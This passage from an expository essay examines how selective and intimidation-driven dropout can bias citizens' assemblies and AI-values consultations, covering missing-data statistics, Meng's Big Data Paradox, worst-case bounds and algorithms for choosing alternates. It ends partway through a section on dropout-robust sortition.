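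People who never attended were more uneasy about speaking in public meetings and about conflict. Each additional point of unease about conflict on a six-point scale reduced the odds of more frequent attendance by about 20%, with age, gender, political interest and other traits held constant. Someone at the top of the scale therefore had about a third of the odds of someone at the bottom. Interest in local politics had a larger effect, multiplying the odds by about 3.5.

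Trust in the local government made no significant difference to attendance, so we can't read low attendance as distrust. The finding also suggests that intimidation would first deter the people most sensitive to conflict, because news of abuse makes people expect conflict at a meeting. These people already tend to stay away, so a few more absences among them would attract little notice.

Kübler and Rochat also asked respondents to choose between pairs of imaginary assemblies. People preferred a lively debate that ended in agreement to either an open dispute or no debate at all. Those who seldom attended were less willing to come if they would know nobody there, and more willing if they could come with friends. An assembly drawn by lot puts its members in the situation these people dislike, because each arrives knowing nobody.

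These choices were hypothetical, though, and in Finland the two sides said they were about equally willing to take part but turned up at very different rates. The respondents were also probably more interested in politics than the 70% of voters who didn't answer the survey.

A panel can look balanced on some traits even after losing many people at this stage. France's citizens' convention on the end of life met for 27 days over nine weekends in 2022 and 2023 to consider whether the country should change its rules on the care of dying people. Its members matched the French population well on sex, age and region. But Apouey, Pénigaud and Santoro found in *Citizens' Convention on End-of-Life (France, 2022–2023). Volumes 1 and 2* that it had too many graduates, managers and people from large urban areas, and too few people from disadvantaged groups.

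Comparing the members with the population doesn't show whether people refused the invitation or accepted it and later left. Both are plausible for a process that takes 27 days. The two problems need different remedies, because better invitations won't keep a member who can't get another weekend off work.

### Between selection and the first day

Months often pass between a panel's selection and its first meeting, and many members drop out just before that meeting or do not appear. Most of the losses in Snohomish County came at this point.

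*Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence on who drops out, using records from 22 assemblies in Canada and three in the United States. Its main purpose was to design a better way of choosing *alternates*, the reserve members who replace people who drop out. In these records, young people, Indigenous people, members of racial minorities, people with less permanent housing and people with the least education dropped out at substantially higher rates than others. These differences largely held in both countries, although a different organisation ran the assemblies in each.

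Assos and colleagues think the likely cause is a series of everyday shocks, such as illness, childcare that falls through, last-minute work or transport trouble. Everyone has such problems, but they are harder to overcome for someone with little money. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it against others. Fear could produce a similar pattern. A tenant in insecure housing may have more to lose from annoying a landlord than a homeowner has from annoying a neighbour, and people who could easily lose their jobs may also have more to lose.

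These records also could not have revealed what happened in Finland. Assos and colleagues based their detailed analysis on the seven assemblies whose records were similar enough to combine. Those records all included gender, age and housing. The American ones also included education and ethnicity, and the Canadian ones included income, Indigenous identity and minority status. None of these traits is an opinion, so if the firmest opponents of a proposal had stayed at home, the analysis would have detected it only to the extent that they were also younger or poorer than the other members.

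The count also depends on when dropout is taken to begin. In two of the American assemblies, a fairly large number of people declined or did not respond when the organisers told them they had been selected. Because of concerns that problems in recruitment had caused this, Assos and colleagues left these people out when they estimated the chances of dropping out. That makes sense if the messages went to spam, but it also excludes anyone who changed their mind after learning they had been selected.

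The group differences also do not predict very well who will leave a particular assembly. For each of three American assemblies, Assos and colleagues used the records of the other two to estimate each member's chance of dropping out. The estimates fitted well in one case and badly in the other two. In one of the assemblies, only one person dropped out. The researchers attribute the poor fits to the data, which did not include facts that organisers believe are important, such as how far members lived from the venue.

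Their method also assumes that members drop out independently, because they are strangers when the organisers select them. This is a fair assumption when people leave because of a sick child or a broken-down car, but it fails when a threat appears in the local newspaper and reaches every member in the same week.

That difference gives organisers a rough test. If each of 40 members has a 10% chance of dropping out for everyday reasons, four will leave on average, and more than eight will leave in fewer than 2% of such assemblies. If 12 people withdraw, something has probably affected many of them at once. The cause could be a threat, but it could equally be a snowstorm or a change of date. The test also misses intimidation that drives out only one or two people.

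### Later sessions and follow-up studies

Long processes lose some members even after they have started attending. *Citizen-informed scenarios to shape energy demand reduction strategies* (2026) describes a British panel on reducing energy use, whose members all lived within 90 minutes of central Manchester. After some members left because of "changing life circumstances", the organisers recruited seven replacements between the fourth and fifth meetings.

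The organizers looked for people to fill the specific gaps left by departing members. They had balanced the panel on traits that included political views and concern about climate change, so they could at least check whether they were losing one side of the argument. Most assemblies can't check this because they don't select on political views. The newcomers had also missed four meetings, so matching the departed members' profiles did not replace what those members had learned.

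In the Finnish experiment, nobody seems to have dropped out after the discussion day. The results of the follow-up survey three weeks later cover all 207 participants. The researchers handed out the gift certificates only at that stage, which gave people a reason to stay to the end.

The nearest equivalent in an AI process is OpenAI's follow-up to its survey of about 1,000 people. The company wanted to test whether scores based on the participants' criteria could predict how people would rank new chatbot answers. Hitzig and colleagues report that 685 of the original participants returned and 297 new people from 31 countries joined them.

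Almost a third of the original group, 315 people, did not take part in the follow-up, but OpenAI may not have invited them all back. If it invited 800 people, for example, 86% of them returned. Some participants may also have been ineligible because they had seen none of the prompts used in the follow-up. It used only 140 of the roughly 1,000 original prompts, and returning participants could rate answers only to prompts they had already seen. If OpenAI chose and distributed the prompts at random, someone who reviewed five in the first study had a 47% chance of having seen none of the 140, and someone who reviewed 20 had about a 5% chance.

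The people who returned could still differ from those who did not. Many prompts dealt with sensitive subjects, and a participant who had found them upsetting, or who regretted giving a political opinion to a technology company, would have had little reason to take part again. The 297 new participants do not resolve this question, because OpenAI recruited them to test whether the scores worked for people who had not written the criteria. Comparing the first-round answers of those who returned and those who did not would be more informative, and the same comparison revealed the gap in Finland.

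In an exercise that takes a single sitting, such as the one Anthropic and CIP ran, people drop out by closing the browser window. The useful measures are the share of starters who finish and the question at which the others stopped. If many people quit at the same question about religion or race, that question is probably why they left.

### Departures caused by threats

None of these studies of dropout identifies a member who left because of threats or abuse. Local newspapers or organisers' files may record such cases, but the documented evidence is mostly about what people fear might happen.

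In August 2016, Ireland was preparing a 99-member citizens' assembly to discuss subjects including the constitution's restrictions on abortion. According to TheJournal.ie's *Poll*, several members of parliament were worried that the assembly's website would publish participants' names, and one asked how to protect the participants. We cannot tell from these concerns whether anyone withdrew or declined an invitation because of the possible exposure.

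Surveys of members are of limited help because they miss people who have already left. The Scottish Government's *Citizens' Assembly of Scotland*, a research report on the country's first national assembly, found that no more than 5% of members at any one weekend felt excluded or disrespected. This is good evidence of how members treated one another, but it is little evidence about abuse from outside. A member who left between weekends because of a threatening message would not have filled in the next questionnaire.

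More basically, organisers' own records of departures cannot show how many people left out of fear if they give no reasons. Recorded reasons can also mislead, because a frightened person may prefer to give another reason, such as a sick child, especially if they do not know who will read the answer. "Changing life circumstances" could cover a new job, a divorce or a warning from an employer.

Suppose an assembly loses 11 members, as the one in Snohomish did, and three of them leave out of fear, though nothing suggests this happened in Snohomish. If each of the three has a one-in-five chance of admitting the real reason, there is a 51% chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) that none of them does and the records contain no mention of fear. If nobody asks the members why they left, that chance is close to 100%.

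Eleven departures are too few to show that intimidation is rare, even if everyone who left explained why truthfully. If none of the 11 mentioned threats, fear could still cause up to 24% of departures in similar assemblies, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 truthful explanations, none mentioning a threat. No single assembly has so many departures, so organisers would have to pool their records.

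The effect of fear is even harder to detect when it keeps people from accepting the invitation. Suppose organisers send out 15,000 letters and 1,050 people, or 7%, would normally accept. If news of threats against an earlier assembly puts off 100 of them, the acceptance rate falls to 6.3%. The organisers would probably attribute the drop to something ordinary, such as the holidays. They would still have 950 people to choose from, more than enough to fill every quota for age and gender.

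Assos and colleagues suggest that organisers systematically record outside shocks and collect data on more traits that might predict dropout. For detecting intimidation, the most useful additions would be a short survey of members' opinions before the first meeting and a record of the date each member leaves. Organisers could then see whether one side was leaving faster than the other, and whether departures followed a particular event, without anyone having to admit to being afraid. But a file linking members' names to their opinions would help anyone who wanted to threaten them, so whoever keeps it would have to store the names and opinions separately.

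## How selective dropout changes the result

A panel of 100 people might start with 60 who support a proposal and 40 who oppose it. If 60% of the supporters and 90% of the opponents stay until the vote, the result is a 36 to 36 tie, even though nobody changed their mind. The panel has lost 28 members, about the same share as the Snohomish assembly lost.

### From a majority to a tie

Let *s* be true support, meaning the share of supporters among everyone who began. Let *r1* be the share of supporters who stay and *r0* the share of opponents who stay. The supporters who stay then make up s × r1 of the original group, and the opponents who stay make up (1 − s) × r0. Observed support *p*, the share of supporters among those who stay, is therefore

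p = s·r1 / (s·r1 + (1 − s)·r0)

In the example, this is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.36) = 0.50. It is often easier to work with the ratio of supporters to opponents:

p / (1 − p) = s / (1 − s) × r1 / r0

The ratio between the two sides starts at 60 to 40, or 1.5. If 60% of the larger side and 90% of the smaller side stay, the ratio is multiplied by 0.60 / 0.90, or two-thirds, and falls to 1, an even split. Total dropout therefore matters less than the difference between the two sides' dropout rates. If only 10% of each side stayed, we would still expect a 60–40 result, though with so few people left, chance could easily shift it.

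A small difference in dropout rates between supporters and opponents can erase a narrow majority. If 90% of opponents stay, a 52% majority becomes a tie when 83% of supporters stay, while a 70% majority becomes a tie only when the share of supporters who stay falls to 39%.

A more general formula also covers ratings and other numerical answers. Give each person a number *G* for their opinion (here 1 for support and 0 for opposition) and a number *R* that is 1 if they stay and 0 if they leave. The average opinion of those who stay is the average of R × G divided by the average of R. Subtracting the true average opinion gives

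bias = covariance of R and G / share who stay

The covariance is the average of R × G minus the product of the averages of R and G. It is zero if staying has nothing to do with opinion. In the example, it is 0.36 − 0.72 × 0.60 = −0.072, and dividing by 0.72 gives a bias of −0.10, which is the ten points the majority lost.

The same formula works for a scale from −10 to +10, like the one OpenAI used. Suppose half the participants rate a criterion +6 and the other half rate it −2, for an average of 2.0. If 60% of the first group and 90% of the second group stay, the average falls to 1.2.

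### Why more participants do not help

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, rewrites the bias as a product of three factors:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here *f* is the share of people whose answers the researchers have, and σ is the standard deviation of opinion, which measures how much people disagree. ρ, which Meng calls the *data defect correlation*, is the correlation between a person's opinion and whether the data include their answer. In the example, ρ is −0.33, the square root is 0.62 and σ is 0.49, which again gives −0.10.

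If everyone agrees, σ is zero and dropout cannot change the result, so a principle that nearly all participants accept is fairly safe. For yes-or-no questions, σ is largest when opinion is evenly split.

The formula uses the share of participants who stay, not the number who begin. If 100,000 people begin instead of 100, and the two sides leave at the same rates as before, the error is still ten points. The usual margin of error still shrinks, because it reflects only chance variation in who is sampled. The table assumes that the people who begin are a random sample of a public in which 60% support the proposal.

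| People who begin | People who stay | Expected result | Usual 95% margin of error | Chance that the margin covers the true 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 72 | 50% | ±12 points | 62% |
| 1,000 | 720 | 50% | ±3.7 points | less than 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 72,000 | 50% | ±0.4 points | practically zero |

With 72 answers, the margin of error is wide enough to include the truth more often than not, but with 72,000 it would be so narrow that it would almost certainly exclude it. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox, in which more data from a biased sample makes people more confident in a wrong answer.

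The *effective sample size* is the number of people in a random sample with no dropout that would have the same typical error. It is approximately f / ((1 − f) × ρ²), or 24 in the example, so the 72,000 answers are about as accurate as those of 24 randomly chosen people who all reply.

Very small correlations can cause similar errors when only a small part of the population answers. Using a large survey from the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it. Suppose polls had collected answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, in an evenly divided electorate. That correlation would arise if 0.95% of Trump's supporters answered and 1.05% of everyone else did. The 2.3 million answers would then measure Trump's support about as accurately as a random sample of 400 people.

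For the same reason, a small difference in who accepts an invitation can matter as much as a large difference in who drops out. Suppose organisers post 15,000 letters to a public that favours a proposal by 60 to 40, and 7% of people accept. If 5.8% of supporters and 8.8% of opponents accept, the pool contains about 525 of each. This three-point gap in acceptance rates has the same effect as a 30-point gap in the rates at which people stay, because the ratio between the two sides' rates is the same. The correlation between opinion and acceptance is about 0.06, and organisers would have no record of the missing supporters.

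Surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in the United States showed the problem on a large scale, with errors that official dose records later revealed. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with figures from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

| Survey | Typical number of answers | Error by mid-May 2021 |
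|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points too high |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 per round | 14 points too high |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 per round | 4 points too high |

In April 2021, the Facebook survey had an effective sample size of less than 10. The errors in both large surveys grew over time, so the surveys overstated both the level of vaccination and how fast it was rising. The small survey's margin of error included the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds.

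Axios-Ipsos used a panel that Ipsos had recruited by post, with tablets and internet access provided to members who had none at home. This recruitment seems to have mattered more than later statistical adjustment. When Bradley and colleagues adjusted one round of Axios-Ipsos using only age and gender, as the Facebook survey mainly did, its estimate was 2 points too high, compared with 11 points for the Facebook survey in the same period.

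Later research found similar errors elsewhere. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found that errors averaged 37% in an Indian survey with about 25,000 answers, against 14% in one with about 2,700. Smaller surveys can also be inaccurate. Bradley and colleagues checked three other small or medium-sized surveys, and two missed the official figure. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German surveys with official vaccination rates and found a median error of 9.8 points. Most of the surveys that began before July 2021 underestimated the rate, while later ones tended to overestimate it, so organisers cannot correct every survey by the same amount.

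These surveys went wrong mainly because of who could be reached and who chose to answer, but people leaving halfway through skews a result by the same arithmetic. With AI values, though, no agency keeps an official record of how the public wants a chatbot to behave, so a 17-point error in a crowdsourced constitution could go unnoticed indefinitely.

### When weighting works

Survey researchers usually correct for missing people by *weighting*, or counting the answers of underrepresented groups more heavily. Whether this works depends on why people are missing. Statisticians distinguish three classes of missing data, which go back to Donald Rubin's *Inference and Missing Data* (1976).

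Answers are *missing completely at random* if members' reasons for leaving are unrelated to their opinions, as when a few catch flu. The remaining members are then a random subset of the panel, so weighting only needs to correct chance imbalances.

Answers are *missing at random* if traits that the organisers recorded fully explain any difference in opinion between members who leave and members who stay. The name is misleading because the two groups can still differ overall. For example, younger members may leave more often and also support the proposal more often. The answers are still missing at random if, among members of the same age, those who leave hold the same mix of opinions as those who stay.

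Answers are *missing not at random* if, among people with the same recorded traits, opinion affects who leaves. Intimidation aimed at one side has this effect. Threats against supporters, for example, give a 30-year-old supporter a reason to leave that a 30-year-old opponent doesn't have.

Bhaskaran and Smeeth (2014), in *What is the difference between missing completely at random and missing at random?*, illustrate the distinction with medical records. Doctors measure blood pressure less often in young, healthy patients, who also tend to have lower blood pressure. If age and heart disease fully explain the difference in blood pressure between measured and unmeasured patients, the readings are missing at random. Body weight is harder to deal with, since doctors may weigh patients because they look overweight. The classification therefore depends partly on what else the records contain. Nobody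 can test whether values are missing at random using the records alone, because the test would require the missing values.

The following example has 1,000 participants, half younger and half older. Support is 90% among the younger half and 30% among the older half, so overall support is 60%. In both versions of the dropout, 720 people stay and observed support falls to 50%.

| | Everyone who began | Those who stay if only age affects dropout | Those who stay if only opinion affects dropout |
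|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 500 (450 supporters) | 240 (216 supporters) | 315 (270 supporters) |
| Older | 500 (150 supporters) | 480 (144 supporters) | 405 (90 supporters) |
| Support before weighting | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Support after weighting by age | 60% | 60% | 54% |

If only age affects dropout, weighting restores the true figure. Each younger participant who stayed counts about twice as much as each older one, so both age groups again have equal influence. Weighting also increases chance error, because the 720 weighted answers carry about as much information as 640 unweighted ones.

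If only opinion affects dropout, weighting by age recovers four of the ten lost points, because age partly predicts opinion in this example. If both age groups had supported the proposal equally, weighting by age would have recovered nothing. Adding education or region to the weights helps only to the extent that these traits also predict opinion.

A survey can be weighted to match the population and still give a wrong result, as the Census survey of vaccination did in 2021. In March, people with at most a high school education made up 14% of its respondents but 39% of US adults. Weighting raised their share to 39%, and the survey also weighted by race, age and sex, but in late May it still overstated vaccination by more than ten percentage points. Unless many respondents misreported their vaccination, vaccinated people in at least some of these groups must have been more likely to respond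 than unvaccinated people.

Evidence from US political surveys is mixed on whether demographic traits explain who drops out or declines to take part. Pew Research Center found that people who voted for Trump in 2016 were somewhat more likely than others to leave its survey panel over the next four years, but that their demographic traits explained the difference. Weighting can correct for this kind of dropout. *Reluctant Republicans* (2022), which examined telephone polls in 12 states before the 2020 election, found that the cooperation rate among likely Democrats was 3 percentage points higher than among Republicans and 6 points higher than among independents. These gaps remained after the researchers controlled for traits such as age. The two findings may be compatible, because the people least willing to talk to pollsters probably never join a panel.

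Pollsters responded by also weighting on political traits. According to the survey firm SSRS, some now ask people how they voted in the last election and weight the sample so that the answers match the official result. Willingness to respond may still depend on something beyond party and past vote. Weighting on opinions is harder because pollsters can measure ideology in a sample but do not know its distribution in the population, according to the course notes *Advanced Topics in Weighting*.

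Organisers can weight survey answers to correct for dropout, but in an assembly they can hardly count one young woman's vote twice because another left. Weighting also cannot restore the arguments that the missing members would have made. Assemblies therefore rely mainly on replacing members who leave.

### The range of possible results

Organisers can work out the lowest and highest possible support without knowing why people left. In the panel of 100, 36 supporters stayed and 28 people left, so true support was 36% if all 28 were opponents and 64% if all 28 were supporters. The gap between these *worst-case bounds* always equals the share of people missing, here 28 percentage points, so a larger panel does not narrow it if the same share leaves.

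Worst-case bounds can settle a question only when the vote is lopsided. With 28% of the panel missing, observed support must exceed 69% before we can be sure that a majority of the original panel agreed. A high threshold makes certainty even harder to reach. In Snohomish, even a unanimous vote of the 29 members who remained would have guaranteed the support of only 72.5% of the original 40, less than the required 80%.

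The bounds also assume that those who stayed gave their real opinions. If six of the 36 remaining supporters vote no out of fear, only 30 votes are in favour and the bounds become 30% and 58%, which exclude the true figure of 60%.

When most people don't respond, the bounds become so wide that they are almost useless. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, apply them to a mid-2024 New York Times/Siena College poll with 1,532 respondents and a response rate of about 1.4%. Among respondents who chose between the two main candidates, 54.4% preferred Trump, with a conventional margin of error of 2.5 points. Without any assumption about nonrespondents, the best estimate is 50.1%, give or take 49.3 points. Demographic weighting can narrow this range only by assuming that respondents resemble the nonrespondents in their group.

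Assumptions about nonrespondents narrow the range considerably. If between 30% and 70% of them preferred Trump, the margin of error falls to 19.7 points. If Trump's support among nonrespondents was up to 10 points lower than among respondents, the estimate becomes 49.5% with a margin of 5.1 points. Dominitz and Manski want pollsters to report margins that allow for nonresponse, so that readers can see how much of the apparent precision comes from assumptions.

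An assumption about who left can sound cautious and still be wrong. Suppose the organisers of our panel assume that between 30% and 70% of the 28 leavers were supporters. The range for true support then shrinks to between 44% and 56%, which excludes the correct answer of 60%, because 24 of the 28 leavers (86%) were supporters. Organisers could easily make this assumption based on experience with ordinary dropout, but intimidation would make it fail.

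### How one-sided the losses would have to be

In a *tipping-point analysis*, researchers work out what the missing people would have to be like to overturn a conclusion. Medical researchers use this method when patients leave a trial. *Estimating treatment effects in clinical studies of Alzheimer's disease* describes one version, in which researchers fill in the missing results with estimates and then make those estimates steadily worse until the trial's conclusion changes.

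In our panel, 36 of the people who stayed were supporters, so true support is 60% only if 24 of the 28 leavers were supporters too. If each leaver was equally likely to support or oppose, in line with the even split among those who stayed, 24 or more would be supporters less than once in 10,000 times. A true majority of 60% therefore requires strongly selective dropout. But a majority of 51% requires only 15 supporters among the 28, which could easily happen by chance. If dropout was not selective, the tie is weak evidence that the full panel was evenly divided and much better evidence against a large majority.

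The conclusion therefore depends on how selective the dropout could plausibly be. *Tipping Point Sensitivity Analysis for Missing Data in Time-to-Event Endpoints* (2025) advises researchers to first compare the recorded traits of those who left and those who stayed, and warns against interpreting a tipping point in isolation. Past assemblies and experiments provide another check. In the Finnish experiment on immigration, the more reluctant side attended at 71% of the other side's rate. If supporters of our proposal were the reluctant side and the ratio was the same, a tied vote would mean that true support was about 58%, and about 22 of the 28 people who left would be supporters. That gap arose at a calm research event, so 24 of 28 is not far-fetched for a panel under threat.

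By the same method, the Snohomish proposal that fell one vote short would more likely than not have passed with the full panel, even without any selective dropout. If everyone present voted, 23 of 29 were in favour. Reaching 80% of the original 40 required 32 supporters, so nine of the 11 missing people (82%) would have had to support it, only slightly more than the 79% support among those present. If each missing person was as likely to be in favour as the members who voted, the chance of at least nine supporters was about 59%. This calculation leaves out how 11 more people might have changed the discussion.

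### Opinions recorded before the first session

Much of this uncertainty disappears if organisers ask members for their opinions before the first session. They then know that the panel began with 60 supporters and 40 opponents, and that 24 supporters and four opponents left. They still do not know how the leavers would have voted after hearing the evidence and the discussion. Suppose the final vote goes as follows:

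| Opinion before the first session | Began | Left | Stayed | Voted for the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For | 60 | 24 | 36 | 33 |
| Against | 40 | 4 | 36 | 3 |

The vote is again 36 to 36, but three members of each camp have changed sides. If the members who dropped out had changed their minds at the same rate, about 22 of them would have voted for the proposal, and support in the full panel would have been 58%.

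This estimate assumes that the final votes are missing at random among people who started with the same opinion. *Principled missing data methods for researchers* gives a similar example, in which students who do badly on a calculus test at the start of a course are more likely to drop out before the final test. If dropping out is random among students with the same first score, researchers can use the final scores of those who stay to estimate what those who left would have scored.

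Organisers can also relax the assumption, for example by supposing that up to a quarter of the leavers in each camp would have changed sides, compared with one in 12 of those who stayed. Support in the full panel would then be between 54% and 61%, a much narrower range than 36% to 64%. The proposal would lose its majority only if the number of leavers switching from support to opposition exceeded the number switching the other way by at least ten.

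An early survey misses later changes of opinion. A member might begin as an opponent, become a supporter during the second weekend, and then leave after receiving a threat. The records would list this person as an opponent who left. A short private survey after each session would reduce the problem, although a member who expects intimidation may give a false answer from the start.

Participants in an online process leave a similar trail if the software keeps what they entered before quitting. Organisers who discard unfinished questionnaires lose this information, sometimes with absurd results. *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart* (Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues, 2008) re-examines a survey the Slovenian government ran a month before the country voted on independence from Yugoslavia. The government would count anyone who stayed at home as a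 no, so the relevant figure was the share of people who both favoured independence and planned to vote.

Many respondents did not answer one or both questions. Counting every uncertain case as a no gave a lower bound of 69.4%, and counting every one as a yes gave an upper bound of 90.4%. The actual result was 88.5%, but an analysis that used only complete answers gave 92.8%, which was higher than was possible for the people surveyed. That analysis excluded respondents who had said no to one question and skipped the other, even though a single no was enough to count them as noes.

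### Models of who leaves

If nobody recorded opinions at the start, researchers can try to estimate them with a *selection model*, which jointly describes people's opinions and their decisions to stay. Our panel shows why the data alone cannot determine the answer. The organisers know that supporters who stayed make up 36% of the original panel, and that opponents who stayed make up another 36%. This gives two equations, s × r1 = 0.36 and (1 − s) × r0 = 0.36, with three unknowns: the share of the original panel who were supporters (s), and the fractions of supporters (r1) and opponents (r0) who stayed.

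| True support | Supporters who stay | Opponents who stay | Result of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 90% | 60% | 36 to 36 |
| 50% | 72% | 72% | 36 to 36 |
| 60% | 60% | 90% | 36 to 36 |

All three explanations fit the result perfectly. Choosing one with a selection model requires an added assumption, for example about the mathematical form of the link between opinion and staying. Molenberghs and colleagues prove more generally that for every model in which data are missing not at random, there is a model in which they are missing at random that fits the observed data equally well. The two models can imply very different answers for the missing people.

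In the Slovenian survey, one set of nine models produced estimates from 74.1% to 89.2%. In a separate 1995 analysis by Rubin and others, two models that assumed the answers were missing at random came close to the actual vote, with estimates of 88.3% and 89.2%, while one that assumed otherwise gave 78.2%. Molenberghs and colleagues consider assuming that answers are missing at random a sensible main approach. The case for that assumption is weaker when somebody is threatening one side, because the threats give people on that side a reason to leave.

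Extra information about the decision to stay can replace some of the guesswork. Some researchers treat people who answer only after many reminders as stand-ins for those who never answer, though the two groups may differ. Organisers could also offer a higher payment to a randomly chosen half of the participants. If more people in that half finished, and support among them was also higher than among finishers in the other half, this would be evidence that supporters had been leaving more often, although the payment itself could have changed people's answers. The comparison would not reveal the opinions of people who would leave at either payment. They may include the most frightened, and their opinions would still have to be assumed.

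## Choosing members and alternates to withstand dropout

Weighting and tipping-point analysis come after the vote. Assembly organisers can also prepare before the first meeting by seating more people than they need or keeping alternates ready, but both approaches require them to guess who will leave. Two recent algorithms make this guess systematically, but dropout caused by threats is harder for them to handle than everyday dropout.

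### Selection by lot under quotas

If everyone accepted their invitation, organisers could draw a panel like raffle tickets. In practice, some groups volunteer far more often than others, so organisers set *quotas*, the minimum and maximum number of members from each group. Assos and colleagues give the example of a 100-member panel for the US state of Wisconsin, with 40 to 44 Democrats, 40 to 44 Republicans, 12 to 20 undecided voters, and 30 to 36 people with a college degree. De Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, put the usual number of quotas at 20 to 30 for a medium-sized assembly. (Sortition is selection by lot.)

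Volunteers report their own traits, and software searches for a panel that meets every quota. The search is hard because each person counts towards several quotas, so adding a young man to fix the age balance may upset the balance of gender or region. No known method finds a valid panel quickly in every case.

Usually many panels are valid, so organisers need a rule for drawing one of them. A common rule, Leximin, makes the smallest chance of selection in the pool as large as possible, to avoid leaving any volunteer with almost no chance. De Azevedo and Gölz propose giving every valid panel the same chance instead. Organisers could do this by repeatedly drawing 40 names from a hat until a draw meets every quota, but that would take far too long. The researchers' algorithm, MaxEntropy, gives the same result much faster. It produced a panel for 78 of 86 real assemblies, and the eight where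 it failed all had quotas on at least eight traits.

Such a draw is as unpredictable as the quotas allow. Philosophers who study selection by lot value this because it makes bribery harder, since nobody knows in advance whom to pay. It should make threats harder for the same reason, but only until the members' names become known.

### Why organisers choose alternates early

Many dropouts come to light on the first day, when it is too late to recruit anyone for a process that lasts several days. Organisers therefore have to choose alternates before they know who will drop out. According to Assos and colleagues, some organisers select a complete second panel in the same way as the first and pay its members to attend the opening day. Others seat extra members from the start, choosing more people from groups in which they expect dropouts.

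The Snohomish assembly finished with 29 of its 40 members. At that rate, an assembly would have to seat about 55 people to finish with 40. At $500 each, the extra 15 members would add $7,500 in payments alone.

A smaller reserve is cheaper but easier to get wrong. Suppose a panel of 40 must include at least one member of a small minority, and the organisers choose ten alternates as a quarter-size copy of the panel. The minimum of one becomes a quarter, which rounds down to zero, so the reserve may contain nobody from that minority. If the panel's only member from that minority then leaves, no alternate can fill the gap.

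### Using past dropouts to choose alternates

Assos and colleagues' algorithm takes as input the quotas, the panel, the volunteers still in the pool, the number of alternates the organisers can take on, and each panel member's chance of dropping out.

The researchers estimate this chance from past assemblies. They take a baseline and multiply it by one factor for each of the member's traits, such as age group, housing or education. To use invented numbers, if the baseline were 40% and the factors were 0.8 for young adults and 0.5 for homeowners, a young homeowner would have a 16% chance of leaving. They choose the baseline and factors that make the dropouts recorded in those assemblies most probable.

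Forty members can drop out in more than a trillion combinations, too many to check one by one. The algorithm simulates 300 of them. In each simulation it flips a weighted coin for every member, so a member with a 16% chance of leaving drops out in about 48 of the 300.

The next step is to solve an *integer program*, an optimisation problem whose decisions are whole numbers, here 1 (yes) or 0 (no) for each volunteer. The solution is the set of alternates that best repairs the panel on average across the simulations. Each repair can use at most one alternate per empty seat.

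This approach judges alternates as a group, which can matter even when only two members leave. Suppose a young member without a degree and an older member with one leave, and the only remaining volunteers are young graduates and older people without degrees. Choosing two young graduates would give the panel one too many young people and one too many graduates, while choosing one volunteer of each type would restore both balances. An organiser who looked for the closest match to each leaver separately could not distinguish between these choices, because every volunteer matches each leaver on exactly one trait.

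Assos and colleagues use two measures of how badly a panel misses its quotas after replacement. *Binary loss* is 0 if the panel meets every quota and 1 if it misses any. *Linear loss* takes the number of people by which the panel misses each quota, divides it by the maximum for that group, and adds up the results. If a panel needs exactly 20 women and 20 men but has 19 women and 20 men, its linear loss is 1/20, or 0.05. With 15 women, it would be 0.25. The binary loss is 1 in both cases.

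The difference matters when the estimated probabilities are wrong. In a very large panel, for example, each renter might have a 1% chance of leaving and homeowners no chance, while the organisers' estimates have the two groups the wrong way round. The organisers therefore keep only homeowners in reserve. At least one renter will almost certainly leave, and the panel will miss its quota. An error of one percentage point raises the binary loss from zero to nearly 1, although the panel may be short of only a few renters. The linear loss stays small, and Assos and colleagues prove that the extra linear loss grows at most in proportion to the error in the estimates.

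### What the algorithm gains

Assos and colleagues compared their algorithm with two simpler methods on three US assemblies. One method, which at least one group of organisers reportedly uses, chooses alternates who form a smaller copy of the panel with the same proportions. The other chooses the closest match for each of the members most likely to leave.

In simulations where the algorithm knew the true dropout probabilities, it beat both methods in all three assemblies. With half as many alternates as panel members, it repaired the quotas as well as organisers could have by waiting to see who left and then picking replacements from the whole pool. A version that assumed everyone was equally likely to leave also beat the simpler methods, so organisers with no records of past dropouts could still benefit.

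The algorithm's advantage was less clear for actual dropouts, where it had to rely on dropout probabilities estimated from the other two assemblies. No method was best throughout, though the two simpler ones did worst for most reserve sizes. The version with estimated probabilities seemed to do best in one assembly, and the version with equal probabilities did best in the other two.

Luck could explain some of this, since each assembly supplies only one set of dropouts. Poor estimates probably explain some of it too, because the version of the algorithm that used estimates did best in the one assembly where they fitted well. But in simulations with six alternates, the algorithm tolerated large errors. Using the estimates was better than ignoring them until the errors reached as much as 40 percentage points in one assembly and more than 60 in another.

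Alternates can also drop out. Assos and colleagues extended the algorithm to simulate this, and the ranking of the methods stayed much the same.

### Planning for an adversary

Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth (2025), in *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition*, doubt that organisers can estimate dropout reliably. Past assemblies did not all record the same traits, and the topic, the weather or a failed email can change who leaves. Their algorithm is designed for the worst case within set limits. It selects a panel that should still be about the right size and balance after people leave, without using alternates.

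They describe the problem as a game in which the organiser chooses a panel and an imaginary adversary chooses the pattern of departures that damages it most. The adversary may move each person's estimated chance of leaving up or down by as much as γ. If the estimate is 10% and γ is 0.15, the true chance can be anywhere from 0 to 25%. The adversary may also link departures in any way, for example by making ten people always leave together. But the expected number of dropouts across the whole pool must stay at its estimated value. The damage is the panel's largest deviation from any single quota, as a share of that quota's maximum, averaged over the adversary's pattern. Panel size counts as one of the quotas.

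The algorithm has two steps:

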